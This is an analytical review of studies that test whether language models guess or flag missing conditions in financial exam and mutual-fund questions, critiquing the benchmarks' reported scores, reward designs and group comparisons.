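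A model could do well on these tests by abstaining often. To guard against this, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) included "none of these" as an option on every item of a reading test but removed the right answer from only some items (*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*). Eleven models chose one of the other options in 10% to 56% of the cases where the right answer was removed, and chose "none of these" in 9% to 27% of the cases where the right answer remained.

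People are also reluctant to choose "none of the above". Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score dropped from 61.4% to 41.8% when that was the right answer. The five models' scores in English fell by an average of 23 points from Revised to NOTA.

Some of the reluctance to choose "None of the above" seems to be a habit that training can change without adding knowledge. Tam and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on questions that included the phrase as an option and another copy on questions that did not. Where the phrase was the right answer, the first copy scored 57.7% and the second 28.5%. On ordinary questions, both scored about 63%. Where the phrase was a wrong option, the first copy scored 54.7% and the second 64.1%, so the training had mostly made the first copy more willing to choose the phrase.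 A NOTA score therefore depends on a model's willingness to pick "None of the above" as well as its understanding of the question.

The missing condition may have some extra effect in English. Tam and colleagues found that scores fell much less in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics, probably because a solver can calculate the answer first and then see that it isn't listed. About half of RealFin's incomplete English questions are simple calculations, so the fairest comparison may be with the 10 and 17 points that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost in mathematics. The average fall of 23 points in English is larger than either.

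But those are stronger models, and Kim and Jung warned them that there might be no valid option. On mathematics questions that Gemini 3.0 Flash reliably solved, the warning lowered the rate at which it chose a wrong option from 31.2%, when the prompt mentioned only the penalty for wrong answers, to 9.1%. The prompt Dai and colleagues print has no such warning. The English results are therefore compatible with a moderate effect of the missing condition or with none.

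The falls on the Chinese questions are harder to judge, since none of these studies includes a Chinese control. DeepSeek-V3 lost 44 points on them, well above the 25 it lost on complete MMLU questions. If missing conditions do add to the fall, the effect is most likely to show up in the Chinese questions. But some of those questions have several right answers, and Dai and colleagues do not explain how they replaced "the correct option" in them.

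### Why accuracy rose when information went missing

Guessing can explain why a model still does well without a condition, but it doesn't easily explain a score 8 to 13 points above Original. If annotators only deleted a premise, a model that guessed every missing premise correctly would have the same information as in the complete question, so it would only match its Original score. The deleted premise might sometimes have been a distraction, but that seems unlikely to account for so large a gain.

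A more likely explanation is that the rewritten questions are easier. In the bond pair that Dai and colleagues print, the annotators did far more than delete the duration; they wrote a different question on the same subject. The complete version states that the yield will fall by 25 basis points and asks which of three statements about the rolldown return is correct. The incomplete version asks how far the yield will fall and offers four figures. The partnership tax question is easy too, because a broadly trained model can simply recall the definition.

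The choice of questions may also matter. If the complete English questions with no incomplete version were harder than the others, the Revised average would rise even if the models behaved the same way.

The larger share of simple calculations in the Revised version explains little of the change in GPT-5.1-mini's score, because the model's published Original scores are similar across question types. Weighting those scores by the Revised mix gives about 80.3%, compared with a reported total of 80.6%.

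A better comparison would put the missing condition back into each rewritten question and change nothing else, so that any difference in accuracy would come from the condition. RealFin has 842 incomplete questions, so this would take 842 extra prompts per model. Replacing the reference answer in the completed questions would also provide the missing NOTA control.

### Scores that do not add up

In Dai and colleagues' tables, accuracy rises from Original to Revised in 23 of 29 comparisons across all fifteen models and both languages. For the Revised version, the tables therefore don't support the abstract's claim of "consistent performance drops when key conditions are absent". For the five general-purpose models, accuracy drops consistently only from Revised to NOTA.

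Dai and colleagues also write that Chinese performance declines by 12% when a condition is missing, but that figure is for GPT-5.1-mini alone. Gemini, Claude and Qwen rose by 11 to 16 points in Chinese, and DeepSeek-V3 fell by 1. Dai and colleagues nevertheless try to explain why models recognise missing information in English but not in Chinese. They propose that Chinese words depend more on context, so a sentence that has lost a condition still seems coherent and misleads the model. This may be true, but a 12% decline in one model out of five is weak evidence for it. The larger Chinese falls in the NOTA version, which all five models share, would have been better evidence.

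Even the one decline is doubtful. The breakdown by topic has GPT-5.1-mini improving in every Chinese subject.

| GPT-5.1-mini, Chinese | Complete questions | Original (%) | Revised (%) | Revised ÷ Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 89 | 33.33 | 36.67 | 1.10 |
| Auditing | 66 | 84.85 | 93.33 | 1.10 |
| Economic law | 60 | 66.28 | 72.97 | 1.10 |
| Tax law | 57 | 67.11 | 73.81 | 1.10 |
| Wealth management | 32 | 45.45 | 50.00 | 1.10 |
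| Reported total | 304 | 80.81 | 68.45 | 0.85 |

Weighted by the question counts in the appendix on the locally run models, the Original topic scores average 58.6%, not the reported 80.81%. No plausible set of counts would give 80.81%, because auditing is the only topic that scored higher and would have to make up more than three quarters of the test. The Revised topic scores average about 66%, fairly close to the reported 68.45%, so the Original total looks wrong. But the breakdown by question type, which is supposed to describe the same replies, supports the Original total, with GPT-5.1-mini losing about 13 points in each of the six types.

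The ratio in the last column is 1.10 in all five Chinese topics for GPT-5.1-mini, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. Marking two separate sets of answers would hardly ever produce the same ratio twenty times, and Dai and colleagues do not mention the pattern.

The English results are similar. All five models score exactly 90.91% on complete portfolio management questions and 100% on incomplete ones, again a ratio of 1.10. Dai and colleagues note the identical scores and suggest that the models share a performance ceiling. But their appendix lists only four complete questions on portfolio management, and a model that answers four questions cannot score between 75% and 100%. The commercial models may have answered a larger set. It is best not to rely on the topic scores for these five models until someone reruns the test or publishes the individual replies.

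The rise in English accuracy is probably real. The English topic scores for XuanYuan3-70B, one of the locally run financial models, do add up to its Original total, and its accuracy rose by 26 points. The size of the rise for the five general-purpose models is less certain.

### Two reasoning models that lost ground

Dai and colleagues later added five reasoning models. Of the fifteen models, only DeepSeek-R1 and the GPT-5.2 series, which they accessed through the developers' own services, were less accurate in both languages when a condition was missing.

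| Answer accuracy (%) | English Original | English Revised | English NOTA | Chinese Original | Chinese Revised | Chinese NOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.50 | 72.81 | 66.93 | 79.27 | 77.54 | 73.31 |
| GPT-5.2 series | 83.80 | 79.23 | 73.21 | 80.24 | 75.39 | 71.16 |

Scores fell by only 2 to 5 points from Original to Revised, and replacing the reference answer lowered them by only another 4 to 6. In the Chinese NOTA version, both models scored more than 20 points higher than the best general-purpose model.

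The medical results suggest that reasoning models may simply be better at choosing "none of the above" when their own answer isn't listed, rather than at noticing a missing condition. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two reasoning models that Bedi and colleagues tested, also had the smallest falls, at 9 and 16 points, even though those questions were complete. Reasoning accuracy would help show which explanation is right, but Dai and colleagues did not publish it for DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5.2.

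GPT-5.2's English totals have the same kind of fault as GPT-5.1-mini's Chinese one. In both the Original and Revised versions, the total is higher than every topic score except portfolio management. All nine topic scores fall from Original to Revised, so the direction of the change in the total is more believable than its size.

### Choosing a figure with "none of the above" available

Unlike the Revised version, the NOTA version offers a way to reject the listed figures. The five general-purpose models did not reject them in 28% to 43% of their English replies and 51% to 69% of their Chinese replies. In most of these cases the models presumably chose a listed figure, although some replies may have named several options or been unreadable.

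When a question is underdetermined, choosing one of the listed figures is an over-commitment, whatever the cause. The control studies change only the explanation for that choice. If a model picks 20 basis points because it tends to avoid "none of the above", the figure is still unsupported, and someone who relies on it is no better off than if the model had assumed a duration without saying so. RealFin therefore provides evidence that these models over-commit when they have to choose from a list.

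The rates in ordinary use could be higher or lower than those percentages, because people don't normally supply a list of possible answers. A list of plausible figures may lead a model to make a choice it otherwise wouldn't, but it may also prompt the model to check its answer against the alternatives.

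## Whether finance-specialised models guess less

Three of the five models that Dai and colleagues class as financial chose "none of the above" more often than any of the five general-purpose models, in both English and Chinese. The other two chose it 20% of the time or less. Choosing it often doesn't show that a model guesses less, because a model that silently assumes a default can also arrive at "none of the above". The models' explanations are better evidence, and only one financial model, Fin-R1-7B, named the missing condition in more than a fifth of its replies.

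### Six financial models

The table also includes DianJin-R1-32B, the financial model that Dai and colleagues put in their reasoning group. The number at the end of each model's name is its approximate parameter count in billions.

| Model | Developer | Starting model | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| XuanYuan3-70B | Du Xiaoman | Llama-3-70B | More pretraining in Chinese and English, then financial instructions |
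| Fin-R1-7B | Shanghai University of Finance and Economics | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60,091 worked examples, then reinforcement learning |
| CFGPT2-7B | Tongji University | InternLM-7B | Pretraining and fine-tuning on Chinese financial text |
| DISC-FinLLM-13B | Fudan University | Baichuan-13B | Fine-tuning, mainly for consulting conversations |
| FinGPT-7B | AI4Finance Foundation | Qwen-7B | A small add-on, trained mostly to judge the sentiment of English financial text |
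| DianJin-R1-32B | Alibaba Cloud | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | About 38,000 examples, then reinforcement learning |

The details of XuanYuan3's pretraining come from *BizFinBench* (2025), a benchmark of business-oriented financial tasks. *BizFinBench* also notes that many general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o, saw financial text in pretraining, so general-purpose and finance-specialised models differ in how much financial text they were trained on and at what stage.

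Fin-R1 and DianJin were developed in similar ways. For *Fin-R1*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) had the general reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write out reasoning and answers for financial questions. They kept the replies that reached the known answer, then had another model grade the reasoning on seven criteria, including coherence, number of steps and relevance to the task. Over half of the resulting examples cover basic business knowledge, such as regulatory compliance and writing financial text. About a quarter involve harder tasks, such as calculations on financial data.

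Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DianJin-R1*, also used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, mostly on Chinese exam questions from a collection called CFLUE. They added English questions from FinQA about company reports, and 1,800 customer-service conversations in which the model has to spot compliance breaches. For reinforcement learning they used 4,096 CFLUE questions.

### What the rewards measured

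Dai and colleagues explain Fin-R1's results by saying that it "is designed to prioritize condition checking before answer selection". The reward that Liu and colleagues describe doesn't support this. Each reply earns

R = R(format) + R(accuracy)

and each part is either 0 or 1. A reply gets the format point if it consists of one tagged section of reasoning and one tagged answer, with nothing outside them. It gets the accuracy point if another model judges that the answer agrees with the reference answer. There is no point for naming a missing condition.

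The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several replies to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a training question left out the depreciation method but had 18,000 as its reference answer. If six of eight well-formatted replies gave 18,000 and two said that the charge depends on the method, the six would score 2 points each and the two would score 1. The average would be 1.75, so training would make the more careful reply less likely. Such questions may be rare in the data, though, and training would then have little effect on how the model answers them.

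Liu and colleagues print a sample reply from Fin-R1 that contains the kind of assumption condition checking ought to catch. The question is whether a company is at high risk of default, given four of its financial ratios and ¥200 million of debt due in six months. The company's size, cash and access to bank credit aren't given. Fin-R1 writes that the company can't easily refinance the debt and answers yes, which matches the reference answer. The ratios may well justify that answer, but nothing in the question establishes the claim about refinancing.

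DianJin's rewards are almost the same, except that its answer has to match the reference exactly. Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-4o remove CFLUE questions with ambiguous wording, which probably reduced the number of underdetermined exam questions DianJin saw. The compliance conversations come closer to teaching a model to check conditions, because the reasoning follows a workflow that tests one condition at a time. But each step checks whether a service agent followed a rule, and the conversation normally contains the evidence, so this is a different skill from noticing that a question lacks something.

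If Fin-R1 does check conditions unusually well, it probably acquired this ability indirectly, perhaps from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning or from its base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### Choosing "none of the above"

Dai and colleagues report the answer accuracy and reasoning accuracy of eight models with openly available weights on the NOTA questions, along with each model's average stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B are general-purpose reasoning models from OpenAI.

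| Model | English answer (%) | Chinese answer (%) | English reasoning (%) | Chinese reasoning (%) | English confidence | Chinese confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1-7B | 84.5 | 77.7 | 42.5 | 41.1 | 93.8 | 90.3 |
| DianJin-R1-32B | 88.3 | 77.7 | 29.2 | 5.7 | 93.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.1 | 84.6 | 20.7 | 1.1 | 95.7 | 91.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.6 | 67.4 | 12.3 | 4.0 | 90.7 | 79.2 |
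| CFGPT2-7B | 75.2 | 54.9 | 8.5 | 11.4 | 82.6 | 81.0 |
| XuanYuan3-70B | 84.7 | 61.7 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 92.9 | 87.9 |
| DISC-FinLLM-13B | 12.3 | 20.0 | 2.3 | 18.9 | 24.2 | 65.2 |
| FinGPT-7B | 3.5 | – | 0.0 | – | 50.3 | – |

Averaged over the two languages, the five general-purpose models chose "none of the above" 52.5% of the time and the five financial models 47.8%. The financial models varied widely. Fin-R1 averaged 81.1%, XuanYuan3 73.2% and CFGPT2 65.1%, all above the best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 60.6%. DISC-FinLLM averaged 16.1%, and FinGPT, which has only an English score, got 3.5%. Moving DianJin into the financial group would raise that group's average to 53.7%, slightly above the general-purpose average, so we can conclude very little from comparing group averages.

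DISC-FinLLM and FinGPT mostly failed even on complete English questions, scoring 13.1% and 2.2%, where random guessing among four options would score about 25%. FinGPT often replied with a sentiment label such as "positive" or a fragment of text. DISC-FinLLM's developers built it for multi-turn conversations, and its interface had no separate place for the test instructions. Dai and colleagues suggest that financial terms push these two models into forced calculations when information is missing, but that doesn't explain their low scores on complete questions. Their NOTA scores are poor evidence of over-commitment, since a garbled reply isn't a commitment to any answer.

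None of the three successful models has the best score in the table. GPT-OSS-120B, which has no special financial training, averaged 86.8%, ahead of Fin-R1 and DianJin. On these figures, a model doesn't need to specialise in finance to choose "none of the above" often.

### Naming the missing condition

XuanYuan3 and Fin-R1 chose "none of the above" almost equally often in English, but Fin-R1 named the missing condition about five times as often. At most a tenth of XuanYuan3's "none of the above" replies correctly explained what was missing, compared with a little under a quarter for GPT-OSS-120B, a third for DianJin and half for Fin-R1. These are upper limits because they assume that every correct explanation came with the right choice. Dai and colleagues report that XuanYuan3's reasoning often settled on a particular figure before it chose "none of the above". This would be expected if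 the model had filled in the missing condition without saying so and reached an answer that matched none of the options.

Fin-R1 leads GPT-OSS-120B by 22 percentage points on 367 English questions, far more than chance would produce, and by even more in Chinese. Without knowing how Dai and colleagues graded the explanations, it is harder to say how much of the lead reflects better detection. Fin-R1 tends to keep reasoning after it has found that something is missing, and a longer explanation is more likely to mention the missing condition.

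The paper's best example of Fin-R1 checking conditions is also doubtful. Fin-R1 reportedly identified that a comparable market price was missing in tax questions and declined to choose an option. This sounds like the paper's sample question on consumption tax, which is complete and has the sale price of similar goods as its reference answer. If so, Fin-R1 had found the right answer and detected that it wasn't among the options. In the appendix, Fin-R1 gets similar credit for rejecting wrong options by checking its own calculations, which doesn't require detecting a missing condition.

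The paper also says that Fin-R1 has the smallest gap between answer accuracy and reasoning accuracy. But in its table, Fin-R1's gaps are 42 points in English and 37 in Chinese, while DISC-FinLLM's are only 10 and 1. A model that fails at both tasks will have a small gap, so reasoning accuracy itself is more informative than the gap.

Stated confidence does not help a user tell these models apart. In English, XuanYuan3 and Fin-R1 both reported confidence of about 93, within a point of each other. Dai and colleagues call XuanYuan3 severely overconfident because so few of its explanations were right, and call Fin-R1 well calibrated. But the prompt asked each model how confident it was in its answer, and in English XuanYuan3's confidence exceeded its answer accuracy by 8 points, compared with 9 for Fin-R1. Fin-R1 did better in Chinese, where its confidence exceeded its answer accuracy by 13 points,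 compared with 26 for XuanYuan3.

The abstract contrasts the two groups using different measures, the fall in answer accuracy for the general-purpose models and mainly reasoning accuracy for the financial ones. No reasoning accuracy was published for the five general-purpose models, so the financial models can be compared only with GPT-OSS on that measure. In English, both versions of GPT-OSS named the missing condition more often than XuanYuan3 and CFGPT2 but less often than Fin-R1 and DianJin. In Chinese, all five financial models with a score did better than either version of GPT-OSS, but only Fin-R1 reached 20%.

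In Chinese, GPT-OSS-120B gave 2 correct explanations out of 175, and GPT-OSS-20B gave 7. Dai and colleagues treat this as a sign that larger models become more committed to their assumptions, but a difference of five replies is weak evidence for an effect of size.

### What the percentages are out of

RealFin has 457 incomplete questions in English and 385 in Chinese, but the models that Dai and colleagues ran on their own hardware can't have answered all of them. XuanYuan3's English Revised score is 84.74%, which is 311 ÷ 367. The nearest possible scores with 457 questions are 84.68% (387 ÷ 457) and 84.90% (388 ÷ 457). Its Chinese Revised score is 69.14%, which is 121 ÷ 175, and no whole number out of 385 gives that percentage.

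The same calculation works for all eight locally run models. All fifteen of their Revised scores match a whole number of right answers out of 367 or 175, the sizes of the NOTA set, and only one would also match a whole number out of the listed totals. The table converts both sets of scores into numbers of right answers.

| Model | English Revised, of 367 | English NOTA, of 367 | Chinese Revised, of 175 | Chinese NOTA, of 175 |
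|---|---|---|---|---|
| XuanYuan3-70B | 311 | 311 | 121 | 108 |
| Fin-R1-7B | 307 | 310 | 128 | 136 |
| CFGPT2-7B | 270 | 276 | 87 | 96 |
| DISC-FinLLM-13B | 73 | 45 | 34 | 35 |
| FinGPT-7B | 13 | 13 | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 318 | 318 | 118 | 118 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 327 | 327 | 148 | 148 |
| DianJin-R1-32B | 324 | 324 | 136 | 136 |

The totals may be smaller simply because Dai and colleagues made NOTA versions of only some questions and used the same selection for both tests. But the selection wasn't even across question types. In Chinese, the scores by question type imply that they kept every simple calculation and judgement question but only 10 of 110 questions on concepts, 3 of 73 on applying knowledge and none of the 40 complex calculations.

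As a result, some of the paper's conclusions rest on very few answers. Fin-R1's accuracy on complex English calculations rose from 26.67% to 100% when a condition was missing, but the 100% appears to be four correct answers out of four. Dai and colleagues infer from the rise that the models had trouble with the complete versions because of unclear concepts rather than weak mathematics.

A bigger problem is that GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and DianJin each have exactly the same score for Revised and NOTA in both languages. Filling each gap the same way every time could produce equal scores, but six exact matches would require the new option to change almost nothing, or the gains and losses to cancel out every time. The paper's caption suggests that these models treat "none of the above" like an ordinary wrong option, but that would lower their NOTA scores, because "none of the above" is the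 right answer there.

It seems more likely that one set of results ended up in both columns. If the Revised results appear under NOTA, then GPT-OSS-120B's 89.1% shows how often it picked the unsupported reference answer, which is close to the opposite of what the NOTA column should measure. If the NOTA results appear under Revised, the 89.1% does show how often it rejected the options, but its accuracy on the Revised questions is unknown. XuanYuan3 and FinGPT also have matching counts in English, but not in Chinese. Fin-R1 and CFGPT2 have different scores in all four columns, so they are the safest basis for claims about the financial group.

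Checking the individual replies would show whether the option lists changed. Until someone does that, the NOTA scores of GPT-OSS and DianJin deserve little weight.

### Why the groups are hard to compare

The models differ in size, age and base model as well as in financial training. Fin-R1 and CFGPT2 have about 7 billion parameters, while Dai and colleagues list Qwen3-Max at about a trillion. DISC-FinLLM and FinGPT date from 2023, before most of the general-purpose models they are compared with. The financial models are also built on four different model families (Llama, Qwen, InternLM and Baichuan), which behave differently from one another.

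Size alone doesn't explain the results. XuanYuan3 is ten times as large as Fin-R1 but named far fewer missing conditions. Dai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning matters more than size. DianJin's results weaken that conclusion. Its starting model and training are similar to Fin-R1's and it has more parameters, yet it named the missing condition in only 5.7% of Chinese replies. Something other than reinforcement learning must therefore explain at least part of the difference between the two. DianJin's developers trained it mostly on exam questions, while Fin-R1's used a broader mix, but the test can't separate the effect of training data from that of size or of how each model writes its explanation.

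The required format may also have affected the two models. Their developers had trained them to write a tagged reasoning section and a tagged answer, with nothing outside the tags. The test instead required named fields for the reason, the answer and the confidence. On the Chinese Revised questions, DianJin scores 93.79% (136 ÷ 145) in the appendix and 77.71% (136 ÷ 175) in the main table, so the appendix seems to leave out 30 replies, presumably because they had no readable answer. On complete Chinese questions, the same arithmetic suggests that the appendix leaves out 55 of DianJin's 304 replies and 79 of GPT-OSS-20B's. A reply that hit the length limit or broke the format would look like a wrong answer in the main tables.

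The way Dai and colleagues accessed a model predicts its English NOTA score better than whether the model is finance-specialised. Apart from DISC-FinLLM and FinGPT, every model they ran on their own hardware scored at least 75%, and every model they reached through its developer's service scored 73% or less. CFGPT2 had a higher NOTA score than GPT-5.2, even though it got fewer than half of the complete English questions right and GPT-5.2 got 84% right. There is no obvious reason why running a model locally would make it better at rejecting options, so the two procedures may have differed in some way the paper doesn't describe.

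The results on the complete Chinese questions suggest the same thing. The seven models that Dai and colleagues ran locally, including GPT-OSS-120B, scored between 3% and 14%, while the seven they reached through a developer's service scored between 69% and 81%. Dai and colleagues attribute the low scores to a conceptual weakness that affects every type of model. But Zhu and colleagues measured 86.7% for DianJin on 3,864 CFLUE questions, which also come from practice material for Chinese financial exams. A model that scores this well probably understands more than 14% of a comparable exam.

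Questions with several right answers may partly explain the locally run models' low scores. Four options allow 15 possible combinations of letters, so blind guessing would succeed about 7% of the time, which is close to what these models scored. Zhu and colleagues told DianJin whether each question had one right answer or several, while Dai and colleagues left the model to work this out. But the commercial models did well with the same prompt, so there must be another cause too. The locally run models' scores on the complete Chinese questions don't show what they can do when nothing is missing, so a tester can't tell whether they are judging well or just tend to choose the last option.

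### A test that allows the model to decline

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *FINTRUST* by taking questions about tables and text from financial documents and removing the numerical information needed to answer them. They asked the model to give a figure if the question was answerable and "None" if not, and to indicate whether it was certain. Since every question was unanswerable, any figure was an over-commitment.

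The second column is the sum of the confident and uncertain answers. The third comes from a separate set of calculation questions with no information removed.

| Model | Gave an answer to an unanswerable question (%) | Correct on complete calculations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.5 | 55.9 |
| o4-mini | 21.5 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.7 | 57.8 |
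| DianJin-R1-7B (financial) | 25.3 | 39.2 |
| Fin-R1-7B (financial) | 28.7 | 32.4 |
| XuanYuan-FinX1 (financial) | 31.2 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.6 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38.5 | 59.0 |

The three financial models fall in the middle, answering 28% of the unanswerable questions on average, against 26% for the eight general models. Fin-R1 answered more of these questions than Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, although it had beaten all three on RealFin's NOTA questions. Its apparent advantage therefore doesn't carry over to a test where the model can decline to answer.

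Fin-R1 reported being uncertain in about nine out of ten refusals, while DeepSeek-V3 reported being certain in most of its refusals. Fin-R1 may have been less sure that the information was missing, or it may have taken the question about certainty to be about the figure it couldn't give.

Some of these shares don't match the 1,000 questions that Hu and colleagues list for this test. With 1,000 questions, every share would be a multiple of 0.1%, but Fin-R1's share of uncertain answers is 0.01%, or a tenth of one question. XuanYuan-FinX1's four shares all fit a total of 77 replies, and DianJin-R1-7B's all fit 79. If the totals were that small, the margin of error for each of these two models would be about ten percentage points, larger than most of the differences in the table.

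The test also concerns missing figures rather than a missing condition. A model without the figures may have nothing to calculate with, whereas a model missing only the depreciation method has every figure it needs and a familiar method to apply, so it is probably more likely to assume a default without saying so. The incomplete questions also have no complete counterparts in the same format, so a model that always replied "None" would get a perfect score.

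### Comparing a specialised model with its starting point

A fairer test would compare each financial model with the model its developers started from, using the same questions and settings. Both would have the same size and original pretraining, so a difference in guessing would most likely come from the later training. Neither Dai and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues included any of these starting models.

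Zhu and colleagues compared the ordinary accuracy of DianJin-R1-32B with that of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the general model it was trained from. DianJin improved on Qwen from 78.0% to 86.7% on CFLUE and from 79.5% to 80.8% on FinQA. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger general model, scored 81.3% on FinQA, so comparing DianJin only with DeepSeek-V3 would hide the small gain over Qwen. Comparing how often a finance-specialised model and an unrelated general model guess could similarly make financial training look better or worse than it is.

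Several comparisons would help to separate the possible causes.

| Model | Compare with | What the difference would reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | All of Fin-R1's financial and reasoning training |
| DianJin-R1-7B before reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Learning from worked examples |
| DianJin-R1-7B | The same model before reinforcement learning | The format and accuracy rewards |
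| DianJin-R1-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Roughly, financial against general reasoning examples |
| XuanYuan3-70B | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Financial training, mixed with different training for conversation |

The intermediate version of DianJin-R1-7B is worth testing because the two training stages can have opposite effects. Zhu and colleagues found that training on worked examples raised the model's FinQA score from 66.7% to 80.3%, and that reinforcement learning then lowered it to 77.7%. Testing only the final version would miss a similar reversal in guessing. Comparing DianJin-R1-32B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a general reasoning model of the same size and family, would show whether any improvement came from learning finance or only from learning to write out steps.

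The test should include complete questions as well as incomplete ones, since extra training might make a model more cautious about all questions. Each model should also be able to reply in the format it learned, with a person or another program extracting the answer. Otherwise the starting model may appear to guess less or more only because it follows the required format better.

A better procedure can sometimes replace specialised training. On the compliance conversations, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model, scored 55.5% when it judged each one in a single step. When Zhu and colleagues had it check the conditions one at a time, it scored 95.0%, close to DianJin-R1-32B's 96.0%. This took about eight calls to the model per conversation instead of one. The result concerns rule breaches, so it doesn't show that the same approach would catch missing conditions, but it does suggest that a general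 model with explicit checks is worth testing when an organisation is choosing a model.

*FIRE* (2026) describes XuanYuan 4.0, a newer financial model whose developers added financial pretraining, worked examples in mathematics and science, and reinforcement learning on tasks from their own business. It reports that the model matches leading commercial models on financial exam leaderboards. Those results indicate how well XuanYuan 4.0 answers complete questions, but not what it would do if a question left out the depreciation method.

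## Testing newer models on open-ended financial questions

HDFC Flexi Cap Fund returned 14.72% a year on its Direct plan and 13.97% on its Regular plan over the same three years. If an investor asks about the fund without saying which plan they hold, a model in a chat can give 13.97% without naming the plan, give 13.97% and specify the Regular plan, give both figures, or ask which plan they hold. In a multiple-choice test such as RealFin, the first two replies would be indistinguishable because both would select the same option.

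Yadav and colleagues let models reply in their own words to questions about Indian mutual funds. In one experiment they supplied a single figure without making clear what it measured. In another they supplied labelled figures for every version of a fund, but the user's question didn't specify a version.

### A figure that doesn't say what it measures

For the first experiment, Yadav and colleagues wrote 22 questions, each with one precise wording and two vague ones. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B answered every version three times, once with no data, once with one record whose field name was ambiguous, and once with a full set of labelled records. The data came from a lookup tool, a program that fetches records for the model, and the prompt included the instruction "If data is provided, use it".

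For 14 of the questions, the figure in the single record was not the one the user wanted. The three models answered these wrongly in 96 of 126 cases, compared with 7 of 126 when every candidate figure was labelled.

One question was about the net inflow into Indian equity funds, which is the money investors put in minus the money they take out. The tool returned a record for the category "Equity" in which the field "growth" had the value 84,955. GPT-4.1 reported a net inflow of 84,955 crore rupees, or about 850 billion. The figure was the month's change in the funds' total assets, which also rise when share prices do. The actual net inflow was 29,329 crore, so the answer was about 2.9 times the correct figure.

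The user's question was complete in this case. The missing condition was the meaning of "growth". A good reply would have said that the record shows growth of 84,955 crore but not whether this is new money or a change in total assets.

A wrong label can also reverse a conclusion. Another question was whether funds that invest in large companies had beaten the Nifty 50, an index of fifty large Indian companies. The funds had returned 8.2%, and the record listed 7.6% for the index. All nine answers were that the funds had beaten the index. But the 7.6% counted only price changes. With dividends reinvested, the index had returned 8.9%, more than the funds, and since 2018 India's market regulator has required funds to compare themselves with that version.

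The gap between 96 and 7 overstates the effect of labels, because the labelled data also contained the right figure. To separate the two effects, Yadav and colleagues gave three small open models the single record again with accurate field names. On the precisely worded questions, the number of answers that put the user's label on the wrong figure fell from 101 to 67 out of 126. These answers came from only 14 questions, so the drop could be due to chance. Nearly all of the drop came from records about a different company, fund, plan or method of calculation. When the record held a closely related quantity, such as the change in assets instead of the net inflow, the number fell only from 59 to 57 out of 72.

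Removing the instruction to use the data did not reduce the false labels. Rewriting the questions to name the field they needed made little difference either. The three original models gave 94 wrong answers out of 162, compared with 96 before.

Yadav and colleagues then tried five more models on the same questions with the single record.

| Model | Wrong (of 126) | Flagged the gap or asked (of 126) | False label on a precise question (of 42) |
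|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B together | 96 | 18 | 26 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 | 88 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99 | 12 | 27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 106 | 16 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 109 | 12 | 34 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 113 | 4 | 35 |

Unlike the other models, GPT-6.1 Sol either pointed out the missing condition or asked about it in every answer that wasn't wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash, also a recent model, did no better than the three older models.

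The last column is the strongest evidence, because a false label on a precise question is a false statement. Even on these questions, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a false label about a quarter of the time. The marking on vague questions was strict, and an answer that correctly named what its figure measured still counted as wrong if it didn't mention the alternative.

An AI model marked the answers. A person with financial training re-marked 50 of them without seeing the model's verdicts, and the two agreed closely on which were wrong (0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Some of the fund figures were illustrative, not real. The error rates depend on how often the record held the wrong quantity, which the researchers chose, so they don't predict how often an assistant in real use would make this mistake.

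Supplying data may itself make models less likely to ask for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most models recognised more than half of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous. When simply asked the questions, the models nearly always answered, and even the model that sought clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Adding retrieved passages made the answers more accurate but made clarifying questions even rarer.

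Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, which makes their recognition of ambiguous ones less impressive. The preference for answering appears in longer conversations too. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), which contains 6,120 simulated dialogues on general subjects, reports that ten models tended to answer too early and did worse as the dialogue went on.

### All the figures, but no word on which the user means

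In their second experiment, Yadav and colleagues used real price records for ten funds and tested eleven models: Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM-5.3, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, gpt-oss-120b, Grok 4.7, Kimi K3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.5-122B. Some of the 148 questions asked for a fund's three-year return, with or without naming the plan. Others came from an investor who had been "investing since 2021", and only some of these said whether the money went in monthly or all at once. Each model answered every question twice, once with the data in a table and once with tools to fetch it, which gave 3,256 answers.

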